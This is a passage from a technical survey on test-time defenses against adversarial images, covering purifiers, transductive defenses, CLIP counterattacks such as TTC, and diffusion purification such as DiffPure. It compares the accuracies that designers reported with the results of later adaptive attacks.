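AID-purifier trains a discriminator, a small network that uses the classifier's intermediate layers to estimate how likely an image is to be adversarial. At test time, it changes the image with ten gradient steps that lower this estimate, then classifies the result.

Hwang and colleagues tested this defense mostly with transfer attacks. They also tried an adaptive attack on a weighted sum of the classifier's loss and the discriminator's output, but it was no stronger than the attacks that ignored the defense. An attacker with more knowledge should do at least as well, so the result suggests the adaptive attack was badly designed. Croce and colleagues used APGD with BPDA on the full defense. The third dataset, SVHN, contains photographs of house numbers, and its perturbation budget is 12/255.

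| Dataset | Static model | Defense, transfer attack | Defense, direct attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 49.3% | 56.0% | 43.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | 23.3% | 32.3% | 18.2% |
| SVHN | 10.5% | 62.0% | 29.1% |

The purifier lowers robustness by about five points on each of the first two datasets. It probably gives the attacker a second network to exploit, because the attacker can choose perturbations that the discriminator will steer in the wrong direction.

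SVHN is the only case in the study where purification improved a network trained to be robust. A longer attack, with 1,000 iterations and ten restarts, reduced the defense's robust accuracy to 25.0%, still well above the static network's 10.5%. But the static network was unusually poor: Croce and colleagues say that standard adversarial training on SVHN can reach more than 40% robust accuracy, with 86% on unaltered images. The purifier recovered part of the robustness that better training would have provided, and it used 40 times as much computation at inference.

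### Does the defender gain by moving last?

There is a general argument that adaptation ought to help. A static defender has to pick a classifier $F$ before the attacker picks a perturbation $\delta$. A defender who adapts picks after him, and in any such game it can't hurt to move last:

$$\max_{\delta}\min_{F} L(F,x+\delta,y)\;\le\;\min_{F}\max_{\delta} L(F,x+\delta,y).$$

The left side is too generous to the defender, though, because it lets him choose $F$ knowing the correct label $y$. A real defender sees only the altered image and follows a fixed procedure that the attacker also knows. If the procedure has no randomness and looks at one image at a time, then the procedure and the network together are one complicated static classifier. The attacker can test any image on his own copy before sending it, so he moves last.

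The defender has a real advantage only if the attacker can't predict the adaptation. That can happen if the defender draws random numbers after the image arrives, or if the adaptation depends on other people's images.

Chen, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks Learned by Transduction*, studied defenses that learn from a whole batch of unlabelled test images, an approach called transductive learning. In their game, the attacker alters a batch, the defender updates the model on it, and a referee measures the updated model's accuracy on that batch. The attacker knows the update procedure and the original model, but not the random numbers the defender draws afterwards.

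This is awkward for an attacker because the altered batch does two jobs. It has to fool the model, and it also determines which model it has to fool. A batch that defeats the current model may produce a new one that it doesn't defeat. Chen and colleagues tried alternating between the two (attack the model, let the defense adapt, attack the new model), but this often went round in circles. Their better method, Greedy Model Space Attack or GMSA, keeps every model seen so far:

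1. Attack the original model to get a first altered batch.
2. Run the defense on that batch to get an adapted model.
3. Find a new batch that fools all the models collected so far, and run the defense on it.
4. Repeat, usually for ten rounds, and keep the batch that did most harm to the model it produced.

The method works because adversarial examples that fool many versions of a model will probably fool the next one.

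Chen and colleagues tested several defenses on CIFAR-10. RMC (runtime masking and cleansing) retrains the network on the 1,024 training examples most similar to each test image. DENT adjusts the scaling parameters in a network's normalization layers to make its predictions more confident. DANN, which Chen and colleagues borrowed from another field and tried as a defense, retrains the network so that its features look the same for training and test images. The table gives each defense's accuracy against AutoAttack transferred from a static model and against the strongest attack.

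| Defense | Static model | AutoAttack transfer | Strongest attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMC, ordinary network | 0.0% | 94.2% | 8.0% |
| RMC, adversarially trained network | 44.3% | 77.9% | 39.6% |
| DENT, most robust of seven networks | 58.0% | 64.4% | 59.3% |
| DANN | 0.0% | 66.6% | 5.5% |
| Adversarial retraining for each batch | 45.3% | 72.1% | 54.1% |

The AutoAttack column is again misleading because Chen and colleagues used the standard software, which returns the clean input when an attack fails. Plain PGD was stronger than AutoAttack in most of these transfer tests, by 13 points in the last row.

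DENT's designers reported gains of more than 20 points, and AutoAttack applied directly to DENT leaves 78.8% accuracy for the network in the table. But across the seven networks, the strongest attacks left DENT between 0.6 points below the static model and 2.4 points above it. An attacker who can choose the order of the images does even better. Chen and colleagues collected up to 256 altered images, sorted them by label and sent them in batches of 128, so that each batch contained only some of the classes. DENT then did worse than the static model on all seven networks, by 2.5 to 7.7 points. DENT's objective rewards spreading predictions evenly over the classes, so a sorted batch probably pushes some images towards classes that aren't there. Accuracy stayed between 35% and 52%, so Chen and colleagues overstate the result when they say that this completely breaks DENT.

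URejectron, by Goldwasser and colleagues, learns from the test batch which images to reject, and comes with proofs for simple classes of model. With a deep network and traffic sign images, it rejected adversarial examples made with PGD, but a different attack produced examples that it accepted. It also rejected every image that Chen and colleagues had brightened slightly, although the classifier labelled 98.90% of them correctly.

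The exception is the last row of the table, where the defender trains a new network from scratch by adversarial training, with fresh random numbers, each time a batch arrives. Chen and colleagues attacked this defense by training ten such networks, finding perturbations that fooled all ten, and testing these on an eleventh. Accuracy was 54.12%, compared with 45.29% for a static network trained the same way. On handwritten digits, it was 94.27%, compared with 86.61% for the static network. *Towards Adversarial Robustness via Transductive Learning* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2021), an earlier paper from largely the same team, also offers theoretical and empirical evidence in favor of transductive learning.

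The gain is plausible, but it seems to have little to do with learning from the test images. The attacker can't see the weights of the network he is attacking, so he is limited to a transfer attack. Hiding a freshly trained network in this way would probably help any defender with enough compute to train one. The 54.12% depends on how good the attacker's substitute networks are, and more or larger ones might lower it. The defense also requires a full round of adversarial training (110 passes over the training set) for every batch, and the defender has to retire the network before anyone can probe it with queries.

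### High attack cost as a defense

Croce and colleagues suggested that the extra computation test-time defenses require might still become an advantage if it forced the attacker to use even more. Yeh, Yu and Lu (2025) took up this idea in *Test-Time Adversarial Defense with Opposite Adversarial Path and High Attack Time Cost*.

An attacker moves an image in the direction that raises the classifier's loss. The purifier is a network trained to move it in the opposite direction, past the clean image, to a point where the classifier is more certain than it was on the original photograph. When the correct labels are known, ten steps in this direction raise an undefended network's accuracy under attack from 0.18% to 99.86%. Without the labels, the gain is much smaller, and one step worked better than seven.

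They combine this purifier with a diffusion model, which adds noise to an image and then gradually removes it. They run two such processes side by side so that an attacker has to differentiate both, and compare the result with DiffPure, which uses a single diffusion process.

| Attack | DiffPure: accuracy | DiffPure: attack time per image | Two paths: accuracy | Two paths: attack time per image |
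|---|---|---|---|---|
| BPDA and EOT | 80.92% | 593 s | 81.25% | 6,881 s |
| PGD and EOT | 46.88% | 3,633 s | 53.12% | 22,722 s |

The attack is six to twelve times slower, and the accuracy is similar or slightly better. The PGD comparison probably used few images, since the defense scored 100% on unaltered images in that test and about 92% in the other. Yeh and colleagues also report 93.75% against DiffAttack, an attack designed for diffusion purifiers, but they note that DiffAttack computes gradients through only one of the two paths. It is therefore not an adaptive attack on their defense. They acknowledge that they may have overestimated the defense's robustness because their gradients are approximate.

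Their starting point is also worrying. They train DISCO, a purifier that predicts each pixel's clean value from features of its surroundings. DISCO had 47.18% accuracy under BPDA, but Lee and Kim reduced this to 0% by differentiating DISCO directly.

Relying on heavy computation to deter attacks has two weaknesses. First, the defender must do the extra computation for every image he classifies, including the harmless ones, whereas the attacker does it only for the images he wants to alter. Second, the attacker's disadvantage is modest. In Yeh and colleagues' timings, an attack takes 103 times as long as purification, compared with 71 times for DiffPure. By their analysis, this ratio grows only with the logarithm of the number of diffusion steps, and a second path doubles the work for both sides. Lengthening a cryptographic key, by contrast, multiplies the attacker's work enormously and adds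 almost nothing to the user's.

Six hours of computing for one image would not deter an attacker with a good reason to alter it. It is a much bigger obstacle for an evaluator, who needs a large sample, because 1,000 images at 22,722 seconds each would take about 263 days if processed one after another.

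## Have the test-time defenses built for CLIP held up?

The nine test-time defenses that Croce and colleagues attacked in 2022 protected classifiers trained for a single dataset. Most of the newer ones protect CLIP, a pair of networks trained on 400 million images with matching text. One network turns an image into an embedding, which is a long list of numbers, and the other does the same for a piece of text. To classify a photograph, the user writes a phrase for each possible label, such as "a photo of a cat", and picks the label whose text embedding points in the direction closest to the image's:

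$$\hat c=\arg\max_c\ \cos\big(E(x),\,T(c)\big).$$

Here $E(x)$ is the image's embedding and $T(c)$ is the embedding of the phrase for class $c$. CLIP can use any labels without being trained on them first. Many other systems reuse CLIP's image network, so people are reluctant to alter it.

*Adversarial Defense in Vision-Language Models* (2026) sorts the defenses into those that update the model during training, those that update it at test time, and those that leave its parameters alone. Defenses in the first group lose a lot of accuracy on unaltered images. In *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back*, Xing, Zhao and Sebe (2025) tested three versions of CLIP that were adversarially trained on one small dataset. Average accuracy on unaltered images from 16 other datasets fell from 61.51% to between 40.25% and 51.02%. Robust accuracy at a perturbation budget of 1/255 rose from 2.70% to between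 20.00% and 28.76%, but that gain doesn't make up for the loss if someone chose CLIP because it works on many kinds of images.

### Test-time counterattack

Xing and colleagues proposed a defense that needs no training, which they call test-time counterattack, or TTC. They added a little random noise $n$ to ordinary and adversarial images and measured how far each embedding moved relative to its length:

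$$\tau=\frac{\|E(x+n)-E(x)\|}{\|E(x)\|}.$$

Under small random noise, the embeddings of adversarial images moved less than those of ordinary images, which Xing and colleagues call false stability. They attribute this to PGD pushing an image far in the few directions that matter most to the classification loss, while random noise barely moves it in those directions. Under larger noise, the adversarial images moved more than the ordinary ones.

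The defense uses this ratio to decide whether to act:

1. Add random noise of up to 4/255 to the image and compute $\tau$.
2. If $\tau$ is at least 0.2, treat the image as clean and classify it with the noise still on it.
3. Otherwise, take two PGD steps that move the embedding as far as possible from where it started, changing no pixel value by more than 4/255.
4. Average the initial noise and the perturbations after each step, with weights of about 2%, 12% and 87%, add the result to the image and classify it.

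The third step doesn't need the correct label. It relies on the assumption that the attacker has moved the embedding to a bad position and that almost any move away from there is an improvement.

TTC raised average robust accuracy on the 16 datasets from 2.70% to 39.17% against ten steps of PGD at 1/255, and lowered accuracy on unaltered images by less than two percentage points. The attacker knew CLIP's weights but did not know that the user was running a defense.

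One of the 16 datasets, PCAM, slightly inflates TTC's average. The task is to tell whether a tissue sample contains cancer, and plain CLIP gets 52.02% of the unaltered images right, about as good as random guessing. The attack lowers this to 0.08% and TTC brings it back to 52.85%. This return to chance-level accuracy accounts for more than three of the 36 points in TTC's average gain.

A budget of 1/255 is also a quarter of the 4/255 usually used for ImageNet. At 4/255, the counterattack raised average robust accuracy from 0.09% to 20.63%. On ImageNet, it raised robust accuracy from 0% to 12.68% but lowered accuracy on unaltered images from 59.69% to 34.00%. For these tests, Xing and colleagues increased the number of counterattack steps from two to five. They acknowledge the difficulty that a real defender could do this only if they knew how strong the attack was.

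### What the successors change

Later designs mostly keep the outline of TTC and replace parts of it.

- Kim and Um (2026), in *When CLIP Sees More, It Fights Back Harder*, object that TTC steers by an image the attacker has already corrupted, and that its on-off threshold can't adapt to the amount of damage. Their defense, MAC, guides the counterattack with several transformed views of the image.
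- Spectral rectification pulls the image's features towards those of its low-frequency content, roughly a blurred version, and away from the features as they arrived.
- Test-time padding, the subject of OpenTrain's *TTP*, first detects adversarial images and then adapts to them.
- ATAC leaves the image alone and corrects its embedding directly.

*ReACT-CLIP* (Malik, Aremu and colleagues, 2026) builds on two earlier defenses, AOM and DefendCLIP, which also work on the embedding. Both average the embeddings of several noisy copies of an image, then move the original embedding to that average and a little beyond. AOM does this to every image, and DefendCLIP only to images that look suspicious. ReACT-CLIP adjusts the size of the correction by measuring how much further the embedding moves under stronger noise than under weak noise. The larger the increase, the more noise it adds to the copies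 it averages. To help decide whether to correct an image at all, it also checks whether the predicted probabilities change when the image is slightly distorted.

*Backdoor as Probe* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) adapts an attack technique, the backdoor, which is a hidden change to a model that makes it respond in a chosen way to a secret trigger. The defense edits one layer of CLIP so that the average shift in its activity under attack, measured on 1,000 adversarial ImageNet images, triggers a strong signal. If the signal exceeds 1.93, a level that 5% of clean calibration images also exceed, the defense takes two gradient steps away from the current embedding and one back towards the region where clean images lie. The edit takes under three milliseconds, and most clean images need no gradient steps.

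All the gains reported below were measured against ten-step PGD. The teams used different sets of images and sometimes different sizes of CLIP, so the table can't be used to rank the defenses.

| Defense | Images | Budget | Plain CLIP | With defense | What the attacker targeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TTC | 16 datasets | 1/255 | 2.70% | 39.17% | Plain CLIP |
| TTC | 16 datasets | 4/255 | 0.09% | 20.63% | Plain CLIP |
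| ReACT-CLIP | 12 datasets | 1/255 | 3.40% | 58.47% | Plain CLIP |
| ReACT-CLIP | 12 datasets | 4/255 | 0.07% | 61.04% | Plain CLIP |
| Backdoor as Probe | 16 datasets | 1/255 | 1.0% | 52.3% | The edited network only |
| Backdoor as Probe | ImageNet | 1/255 | 0.3% | 27.2% | The edited network and its signal |

Only the last row comes from an attack designed to get past the defense.

### Scores that rise with the budget

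Even without an adaptive attack, some of these figures can't be right. Malik and colleagues ran several defenses on the same 12 datasets at four budgets, always computing the attack on plain CLIP:

| Defense | No attack | 1/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.52% | 3.40% | 0.07% | 0.03% | 0.02% |
| TTC | 62.57% | 32.35% | 23.31% | 9.74% | 5.52% |
| MAC | 66.14% | 23.72% | 33.29% | 18.98% | 8.75% |
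| AOM | 50.60% | 55.86% | 49.62% | 30.83% | 13.33% |
| ReACT-CLIP | 65.38% | 58.47% | 61.04% | 59.92% | 59.83% |

An attacker with a budget of 4/255 can also use a perturbation of 1/255, or none, so true robust accuracy can't rise with the budget or exceed accuracy on unaltered images. Yet MAC's measured accuracy rises with the budget, and AOM's exceeds its accuracy on unaltered images. ReACT-CLIP's measured accuracy also rises at some budgets and is nearly flat up to 16/255. In another test, on nine datasets with 100 steps of PGD, it kept 64.25% at 16/255, against 64.59% with no attack. The scores are this flat because the attack targets the wrong model, not because the gradients are masked, as flat scores usually suggest.

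Malik and colleagues explain that weak adversarial images are harder to tell from clean ones, so the defense leaves some of them uncorrected. That is probably true, and an attacker could exploit it. A strong attack on plain CLIP moves the embedding so far that the defense is almost certain to detect it, so a careful attacker would move it less.

They also point out a scoring problem they call label leakage. Suppose CLIP already mistakes a certain cat for a dog. The attack still pushes the embedding away from "cat", the correct label, so a defense that reverses the push moves it towards "cat". The image then counts as a success, although the defense would have got it wrong without the attack. Malik and colleagues say the published evaluations of AOM and DefendCLIP did not correct for this. In their own tests, they attack only the images that plain CLIP gets right. Leakage may also explain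 why Wang and colleagues' defense scored higher on aircraft photographs under attack (22.4%) than without one (20.7%).

A better attack on plain CLIP can be enough to defeat TTC. Wang and colleagues tested TTC on four groups of datasets with PGD and a version of AutoAttack's targeted APGD, both at 4/255. Its accuracy was 1.2% to 14.7% under PGD and 0% to 0.6% under APGD. Malik and colleagues measured 23.56% for TTC under AutoAttack at the same budget. The two teams used different networks and images, which may explain part of the gap. AutoAttack's early stopping may also contribute, as it made some of the 2022 defenses look stronger than they were.

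### The assumption that CLIP-MAD attacks

*You Don't Protect if You Don't Expect* (ICML 2026) reports that six recent state-of-the-art test-time defenses for CLIP fail under basic adaptive attacks, and that their designers had substantially overestimated their robustness. It also finds that each defense computes a measurement that supposedly differs between clean and adversarial images, and uses it to decide whether to keep or change CLIP's prediction. TTC's ratio $\tau$ is a measurement of this kind.

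Such measurements are there for a good reason. Correcting every image damages the clean ones, and almost all the images that a real system receives are clean. Xing and colleagues varied TTC's threshold at a budget of 1/255 and measured both sides of the trade:

| Threshold for $\tau$ | Robust accuracy | Accuracy on unaltered images |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 4.56% | 61.63% |
| 0.10 | 18.14% | 61.46% |
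| 0.20 | 39.17% | 59.75% |
| 0.30 | 43.89% | 54.18% |
| 0.40 | 44.52% | 47.75% |

With a threshold of 0.4, TTC counterattacks far more images, and its accuracy on unaltered images falls nearly 14 points below plain CLIP's. With a threshold of 0.05, it counterattacks almost no images and gives almost no protection. An attacker can cause this second failure at any threshold by finding an image that CLIP mislabels and whose embedding moves enough under noise to look clean. TTC then only adds random noise, which in Xing and colleagues' tests left 3.86% robust accuracy, barely more than plain CLIP's 2.70%.

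An image can be misclassified without being unusually stable. The designers saw this difference in stability in images made by one kind of attack, which tries to maximize plain CLIP's classification loss, but the perturbation budget contains many other adversarial images. The difference also changes sign with the amount of noise and is less clear when the attack is weak. Malik and colleagues found that a test based on noise alone caught 99.87% of adversarial images at 4/255 but 85.15% at 1/255, and wrongly flagged about a quarter of the clean images.

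The study's own attack, CLIP-MAD (Manipulating Assumed Difference), exploits this. It spreads the adversarial images over a wider range, so that the measurement no longer separates them from clean ones, and it does this without computing full gradients. It can also be added to existing attacks to make them stronger. In experiments on 13 datasets, it markedly reduced the robustness of various test-time defenses. This agrees with the 2022 results on ordinary classifiers, and it is more useful than six separate failures because it gives people a way to attack the next defense of this type.

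### How defenders answer

Xing and colleagues knew of the 2022 results and cite them among TTC's limitations. They also sketch an adaptive attack, in which the attacker approximates the counterattack by one gradient step and raises the loss on the resulting image:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon} L\big(E(x'+n+\eta\,\nabla_n\|E(x'+n)-E(x')\|),\,y\big),\qquad x'=x+\delta .$$

Here $n$ is the random starting noise and $\eta$ is the step size. They write that this may break the defense but give no results for it.

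Malik and colleagues defend the weaker test. They argue that in practice an attacker can download CLIP but doesn't know what the user does to each image, and they name five other defenses tested under the same assumption, including TTC, AOM, DefendCLIP and MAC. That reasonably describes someone who alters an image once and posts it online for unknown systems to read. But Malik and colleagues' code is public, and an attacker who only suspects a defense can account for the common types. The protection may also be small outside classification. Wang and colleagues tried two existing attacks at 16/255 on LLaVA, a chatbot that uses CLIP to process images. On a scale where captions of unaltered images score 100, their defense raised the scores for attacked images from 21.1 to 24.6 under one attack and from 19.1 to 23.6 under the other.

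Some newer papers do include adaptive tests. ATAC's designers report that it is effective against adaptive attacks. Wang and colleagues subtract a penalty from the attacker's loss whenever the signal $p(x)$ exceeds its threshold of 1.93:

$$L_{\text{cls}}(x)-\beta\,\max(p(x)-1.93,\ 0).$$

On ImageNet at 1/255, the defense kept 39.6% accuracy with $\beta=0$, 34.0% with 0.01, 27.2% with 0.1 and 34.7% with 1. The attack removed almost a third of the robustness, but 27.2% is still far above plain CLIP's accuracy.

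That figure is probably well above the true one. The attack took only ten steps and never ran the repair stage to compute the classifier's final input. Its two terms can also conflict, as in some of the attacks that Tramèr and colleagues examined. An image that withstands the attack at one value of $\beta$ may fail at another, so just taking the worst result per image over the four values would probably give less than 27.2%.

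*ReACT-CLIP* appeared in August 2026 and *Backdoor as Probe* in September, soon after the ICML conference. Neither cites the CLIP-MAD study or the 2022 re-evaluation, and both rely on the kind of measurement that CLIP-MAD manipulates. Their authors may not have seen the CLIP-MAD study in time.

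## How robust is diffusion purification once the attack goes through the purifier?

Most defenses built for CLIP have been tested only against attacks that were not adapted to them. Diffusion purification, which cleans an image with a generative model before an ordinary classifier labels it, has been tested much more harshly, with at least six teams attacking it since 2022. On CIFAR-10, the robust accuracy of its best-known version has fallen about a third below the reported figure, and considerably further under stricter scoring.

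### DiffPure

A diffusion model is a neural network that has learned to remove random noise from pictures. It can generate a new picture by starting from pure noise and removing a little at a time. Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, used one to clean images instead. Their defense, DiffPure, has three stages:

1. Mix the image with random noise, up to a chosen level.
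2. Let the diffusion model remove the noise in many small steps, each of which also adds a little fresh noise.
3. Classify the result.

Neither network sees adversarial examples during training, and one purifier can protect any classifier for the same kind of picture. The first stage needs only one formula:

$$x(t^*)=\sqrt{\alpha(t^*)}\,x_a+\sqrt{1-\alpha(t^*)}\,n,\qquad \alpha(t)=e^{-\int_0^t\beta(s)\,ds}.$$

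Here $x_a$ is the image as it arrives, $n$ is normally distributed noise drawn independently for each pixel value, and $\beta$ is a fixed schedule for how fast noise is added. Time runs from 0, where there is no noise, to 1, where the image is almost entirely noise. Nie and colleagues stop at $t^*=0.1$ on CIFAR-10 and 0.15 on ImageNet. With the usual schedule, $\alpha(0.1)$ is about 0.90, so the image keeps 95% of its contrast and gains noise with a standard deviation of 0.32. Diffusion models rescale pixel values to run from −1 to 1, which makes the budget of 8/255 equal to 0.063. The noise's standard deviation is therefore about five times the largest change the attacker can make to a pixel value.

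Nie and colleagues prove that adding noise narrows the gap between clean and adversarial images. Treat the clean images and the adversarial ones as two probability distributions, $p$ and $q$, and add noise to both. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how different two distributions are, then never increases:

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial t}D_{KL}(p_t\,\|\,q_t)\le 0 .$$

With enough noise, a clean image and its adversarial copy become almost indistinguishable, and a good diffusion model should return a clean image from either. But too much noise also destroys what the image shows, so $t^*$, which sets the amount of noise, is a compromise. In the paper's tests, accuracy on unaltered images fell steadily as $t^*$ rose, while robust accuracy rose and then fell.

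The proof does not quantify the gap that remains at $t^*=0.1$, which can be large for a single image. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values. If the attacker changes every value by the full budget, someone who knew the pattern could detect it by summing its effect over all of them, because the total would be ten times the standard deviation of the summed noise. The noise hides the perturbation at any one pixel but not across the whole image, so the networks that follow can still respond to it.

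A second theorem bounds the distance between the purified image and the clean one by the size of the perturbation plus two terms that grow with $t^*$. This bound is never smaller than the perturbation itself, so it can't show that purifying helps.

DiffPure's measured results were impressive, though. Nie and colleagues ran AutoAttack on 512 images per dataset, averaging each gradient over 20 random draws, and compared DiffPure with adversarially trained models of similar size.

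| Data and classifier | No attack | AutoAttack | Best adversarially trained model in the comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28-10 | 89.02% | 70.64% | 65.24% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 67.79% | 40.93% | 37.89% |
| ImageNet, WideResNet-50-2 | 71.16% | 44.39% | 39.25% |
| ImageNet, DeiT-S | 73.63% | 43.18% | 35.50% |

DiffPure also seemed to resist attacks it was not prepared for. Under StAdv, which shifts pixels slightly instead of changing their values, DiffPure had 55.0% accuracy, while a network adversarially trained against ordinary pixel changes had 4.8%.

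Another of their experiments suggests that much of the robustness came from the fresh noise added during the denoising steps. When they removed it, so that only the first stage was random, robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 70.64% to 39.86%, while accuracy on unaltered images rose slightly.

### Better gradients

To compute the gradient through DiffPure, an attacker has to differentiate through about a hundred consecutive runs of a large network, and storing the intermediate results takes more memory than a graphics card has. Nie and colleagues saved memory with the adjoint method, which had also inflated SODEF's score.

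Lee and Kim replaced the adjoint method with a surrogate process. A diffusion model can remove the same total amount of noise in a few large steps or in many small ones, with similar results. The attacker therefore differentiates directly through a version of the purifier with few steps and uses that gradient to attack the full one. Under the same PGD attack, with averaging over random draws, DiffPure kept 74.38% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with adjoint gradients and 46.84% with surrogate ones.

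The drop was larger for GDMP, a similar defense that purifies each CIFAR-10 image four times and steers the result towards the input. Its paper reported about 90% robust accuracy against an attack that ignored the purifier. Attacking with BPDA lowered this to 75.59%, and attacking with the surrogate process lowered it to 24.06%.

With the better gradients, AutoAttack left DiffPure with 63.60% accuracy, almost 17 points more than plain PGD did. Much of this gap is probably due to the early stopping that Liu and colleagues found in AutoAttack's randomized mode.

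Later teams computed the exact gradient by checkpointing. The attacker saves only the intermediate images, then recomputes each step when the backward pass reaches it. This requires one extra run of the purifier and very little memory. *DiffAttack* (Kang, Song and Li, 2023) also added a loss at each denoising step to push the purifier away from its normal path. *DiffBreak* (Kassis, Hengartner and Yu, 2024) implemented checkpointing more carefully and used it with AutoAttack.

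The table collects the scores for DiffPure with the same type of classifier, when each adversarial image gets one final purification and one label.

| Measured by | Attack | Gradient | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nie and colleagues | BPDA and EOT | Crude stand-in for the purifier | 81.40% |
| Lee and Kim | PGD and EOT | Adjoint | 74.38% |
| Nie and colleagues | AutoAttack | Adjoint | 70.64% |
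| Liu and colleagues | PGD, 200 steps of 20 draws | Exact | 48.93% |
| Kassis and colleagues | AutoAttack, 10 steps of 128 draws | Exact | 48.05% |
| Designers of DiffAttack | DiffAttack | Their own method | 46.88% |
| Lee and Kim | PGD and EOT, 200 steps | Surrogate | 46.84% |

The last four measurements agree to within about two points, which is unusual for a defense of this kind, even though they used different attacks and different samples of images. A stronger attack may still exist, but 47% is a much better estimate than 70%, and it is well below the 65.24% that adversarial training had already reached on the same network.

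### When the attacker knows the noise

The usual white-box attacker knows the purifier but not the random numbers it will draw. Liu and colleagues also gave the attacker these numbers, to measure how much of the robustness depends on them. They tested a version of DiffPure with a smaller diffusion model on 1,024 CIFAR-10 images. Without a purifier, the classifier has 0% robust accuracy.

| What the attacker knows about the random numbers | Robust accuracy |
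|---|---|
| Nothing | 47.27% |
| The noise added at the start | 45.41% |
| The noise added during denoising | 35.25% |
| Both | 16.80% |

About 30 of the 47 points depend on the attacker not knowing the random noise draws. If the first stage had removed the perturbation's effect, knowing the noise would not have helped the attacker much. In a second version, with no randomness in the denoising, knowing the starting noise was enough for the attacker to remove almost all the robustness.

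These figures do not mean that DiffPure's true robust accuracy is 16.80%, because a real attacker can't know the noise in advance without predicting the random number generator, which the standard definition of robustness doesn't allow. The experiment separates two factors that a single score combines, the purifier's ability to remove a perturbation and the attacker's difficulty in finding one perturbation that works for many draws of the noise.

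The purifier's randomness is a real obstacle. Liu and colleagues gave the attacker 128 possible sets of noise to attack at once, using an averaged gradient. The loss rose much less than when the attacker targeted one known set, so a perturbation tuned to one draw works less well on the others. In most of the randomized defenses that Gao and colleagues examined, by contrast, averaging hardly mattered.

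This is harder to reconcile with an earlier test by Lucas and colleagues, in which DiffPure kept 67% accuracy with the same noise every time. Their attack left 88% accuracy when the noise was fresh, far above what anyone finds now, so it was probably too weak to show how much robustness DiffPure lost when the noise was fixed.

### Scoring the worst of ten

If an adversarial image fails on some draws and not on others, one final classification gives a noisy verdict on it. It also ignores the attacker's ability to send the image again. Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *DiffHammer*, classified each image with $N=10$ separate purifications and reported two scores. Write $A_{ij}=1$ if purification $i$ of image $j$ ends in a wrong label, and $S$ for the number of images:

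$$\text{average}=1-\frac{1}{NS}\sum_{i,j}A_{ij},\qquad \text{worst of }N=1-\frac{1}{S}\sum_j\max_i A_{ij}.$$

The first measure is the ordinary one with less noise. Under the second, an image counts as robust only if the classifier labels it correctly after all ten purifications. This suits a setting like a login screen, where an attacker needs only one success.

They tested the purifiers DiffPure, GDMP and likelihood maximization, which adjusts the image to raise its probability under a diffusion model. The figures are for 512 CIFAR-10 images, with the average first and the worst of ten second.

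| Attack | DiffPure | GDMP | Likelihood maximization |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.98% / 76.56% | 93.26% / 83.79% | 87.77% / 74.61% |
| PGD and EOT | 52.73% / 31.05% | 49.41% / 36.91% | 17.99% / 9.38% |
| DiffHammer | 42.54% / 22.66% | 41.64% / 27.54% | 16.15% / 8.01% |

In the first row, DiffPure mislabels almost a quarter of unaltered images at least once in ten runs, because purification alone sometimes turns a picture into something else. If an attacker can resubmit images, the baseline accuracy for the other rows is therefore 76.56% rather than 90.98%. Under attack, 46.3% of the images fooled DiffPure on some purifications but not on others.

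A "worst of ten" evaluation can also purify each image far more than ten times. Wang and colleagues run ten purifications at every iteration of the attack and keep the lowest result, and Kassis and colleagues stop as soon as any purification fails. Over 100 iterations, that is up to 1,000 purifications per image. An image with a 0.5% chance of failing per purification has about a 5% chance of failing at least once in ten purifications and a 99% chance in 1,000.

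The worst-of-ten score is fair against an attacker who submits every intermediate image to the real system. An attacker who works on a private copy gains less, because the real system draws new noise and may label the lucky image correctly. Counting one lucky misclassification as a success also made AutoAttack's randomized mode too weak, but here it exaggerates the attacker's success. The score is therefore best read as the result of repeated resubmission, not as robust accuracy in the leaderboard's sense.

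### Five faults in the gradients

Kassis and colleagues argue that even the exact gradients in earlier work were not quite exact. They list five problems:

- Earlier attacks averaged too few random draws, because their code purified copies one after another. Kassis and colleagues purify up to 128 copies in parallel.
- A widely used software library rounds the time steps, so the backward pass may evaluate the diffusion model at slightly different times from the forward pass.
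- Some code drew new random numbers in the backward pass. This does no harm in DiffPure, where the noise cancels in the gradient, but it can in purifiers whose later steps depend on it.
- GDMP compares its output with the incoming image at every step, and earlier attacks ignored the gradient that flows through this comparison.
- DiffHammer's code used a version of Lee and Kim's surrogate process, and implemented it incorrectly.

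The fourth problem led to a large overestimate of the robustness of MimicDiffusion, a 2024 purifier that builds its output from pure noise and uses the incoming image only as a guide. The attacker can affect the output only through that guidance, and differentiating it requires second derivatives, which standard software does not compute by default. MimicDiffusion's reported robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 92.67%. When Kassis and colleagues included the missing gradient, accuracy fell to 25.78% with a majority vote over 128 copies, and to 2.73% when a single misclassified copy counted as a successful attack.

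They then repeated the attacks from the DiffHammer paper with corrected gradients. These tests used 256 images, so a score near 40% is uncertain by about six percentage points either way. The sample is small because the attacks are slow. One attack step on ten copies of an image takes about 17 seconds on an A100 graphics card, so 100 steps take nearly half an hour per image. At that rate, 256 images take about five days, and the full CIFAR-10 test set of 10,000 images would take more than six months.

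| Purifier | Attack | Worst of 10, as Wang and colleagues measured it | Worst of 10, corrected gradients | Majority of 10, corrected gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | No additions | 31.05% | 17.19% | 39.45% |
| DiffPure | DiffAttack | 33.79% | 15.63% | 39.45% |
| DiffPure | DiffHammer | 22.66% | 10.16% | 38.28% |
| GDMP | No additions | 36.91% | 7.03% | 16.80% |
| GDMP | DiffAttack | 37.70% | 3.91% | 14.45% |
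| GDMP | DiffHammer | 27.54% | 7.81% | 25.39% |

Kassis and colleagues give DiffPure's earlier score under the plain attack as 36.91%. In Wang and colleagues' table, that figure belongs to GDMP and DiffPure has 31.05%, so the two numbers seem to have been swapped. With the corrected gradients, DiffPure's score fell to 17.19%, a drop of about 14 points rather than 20. Some of that drop may come from the different samples, or from using AutoAttack where Wang and colleagues used PGD.

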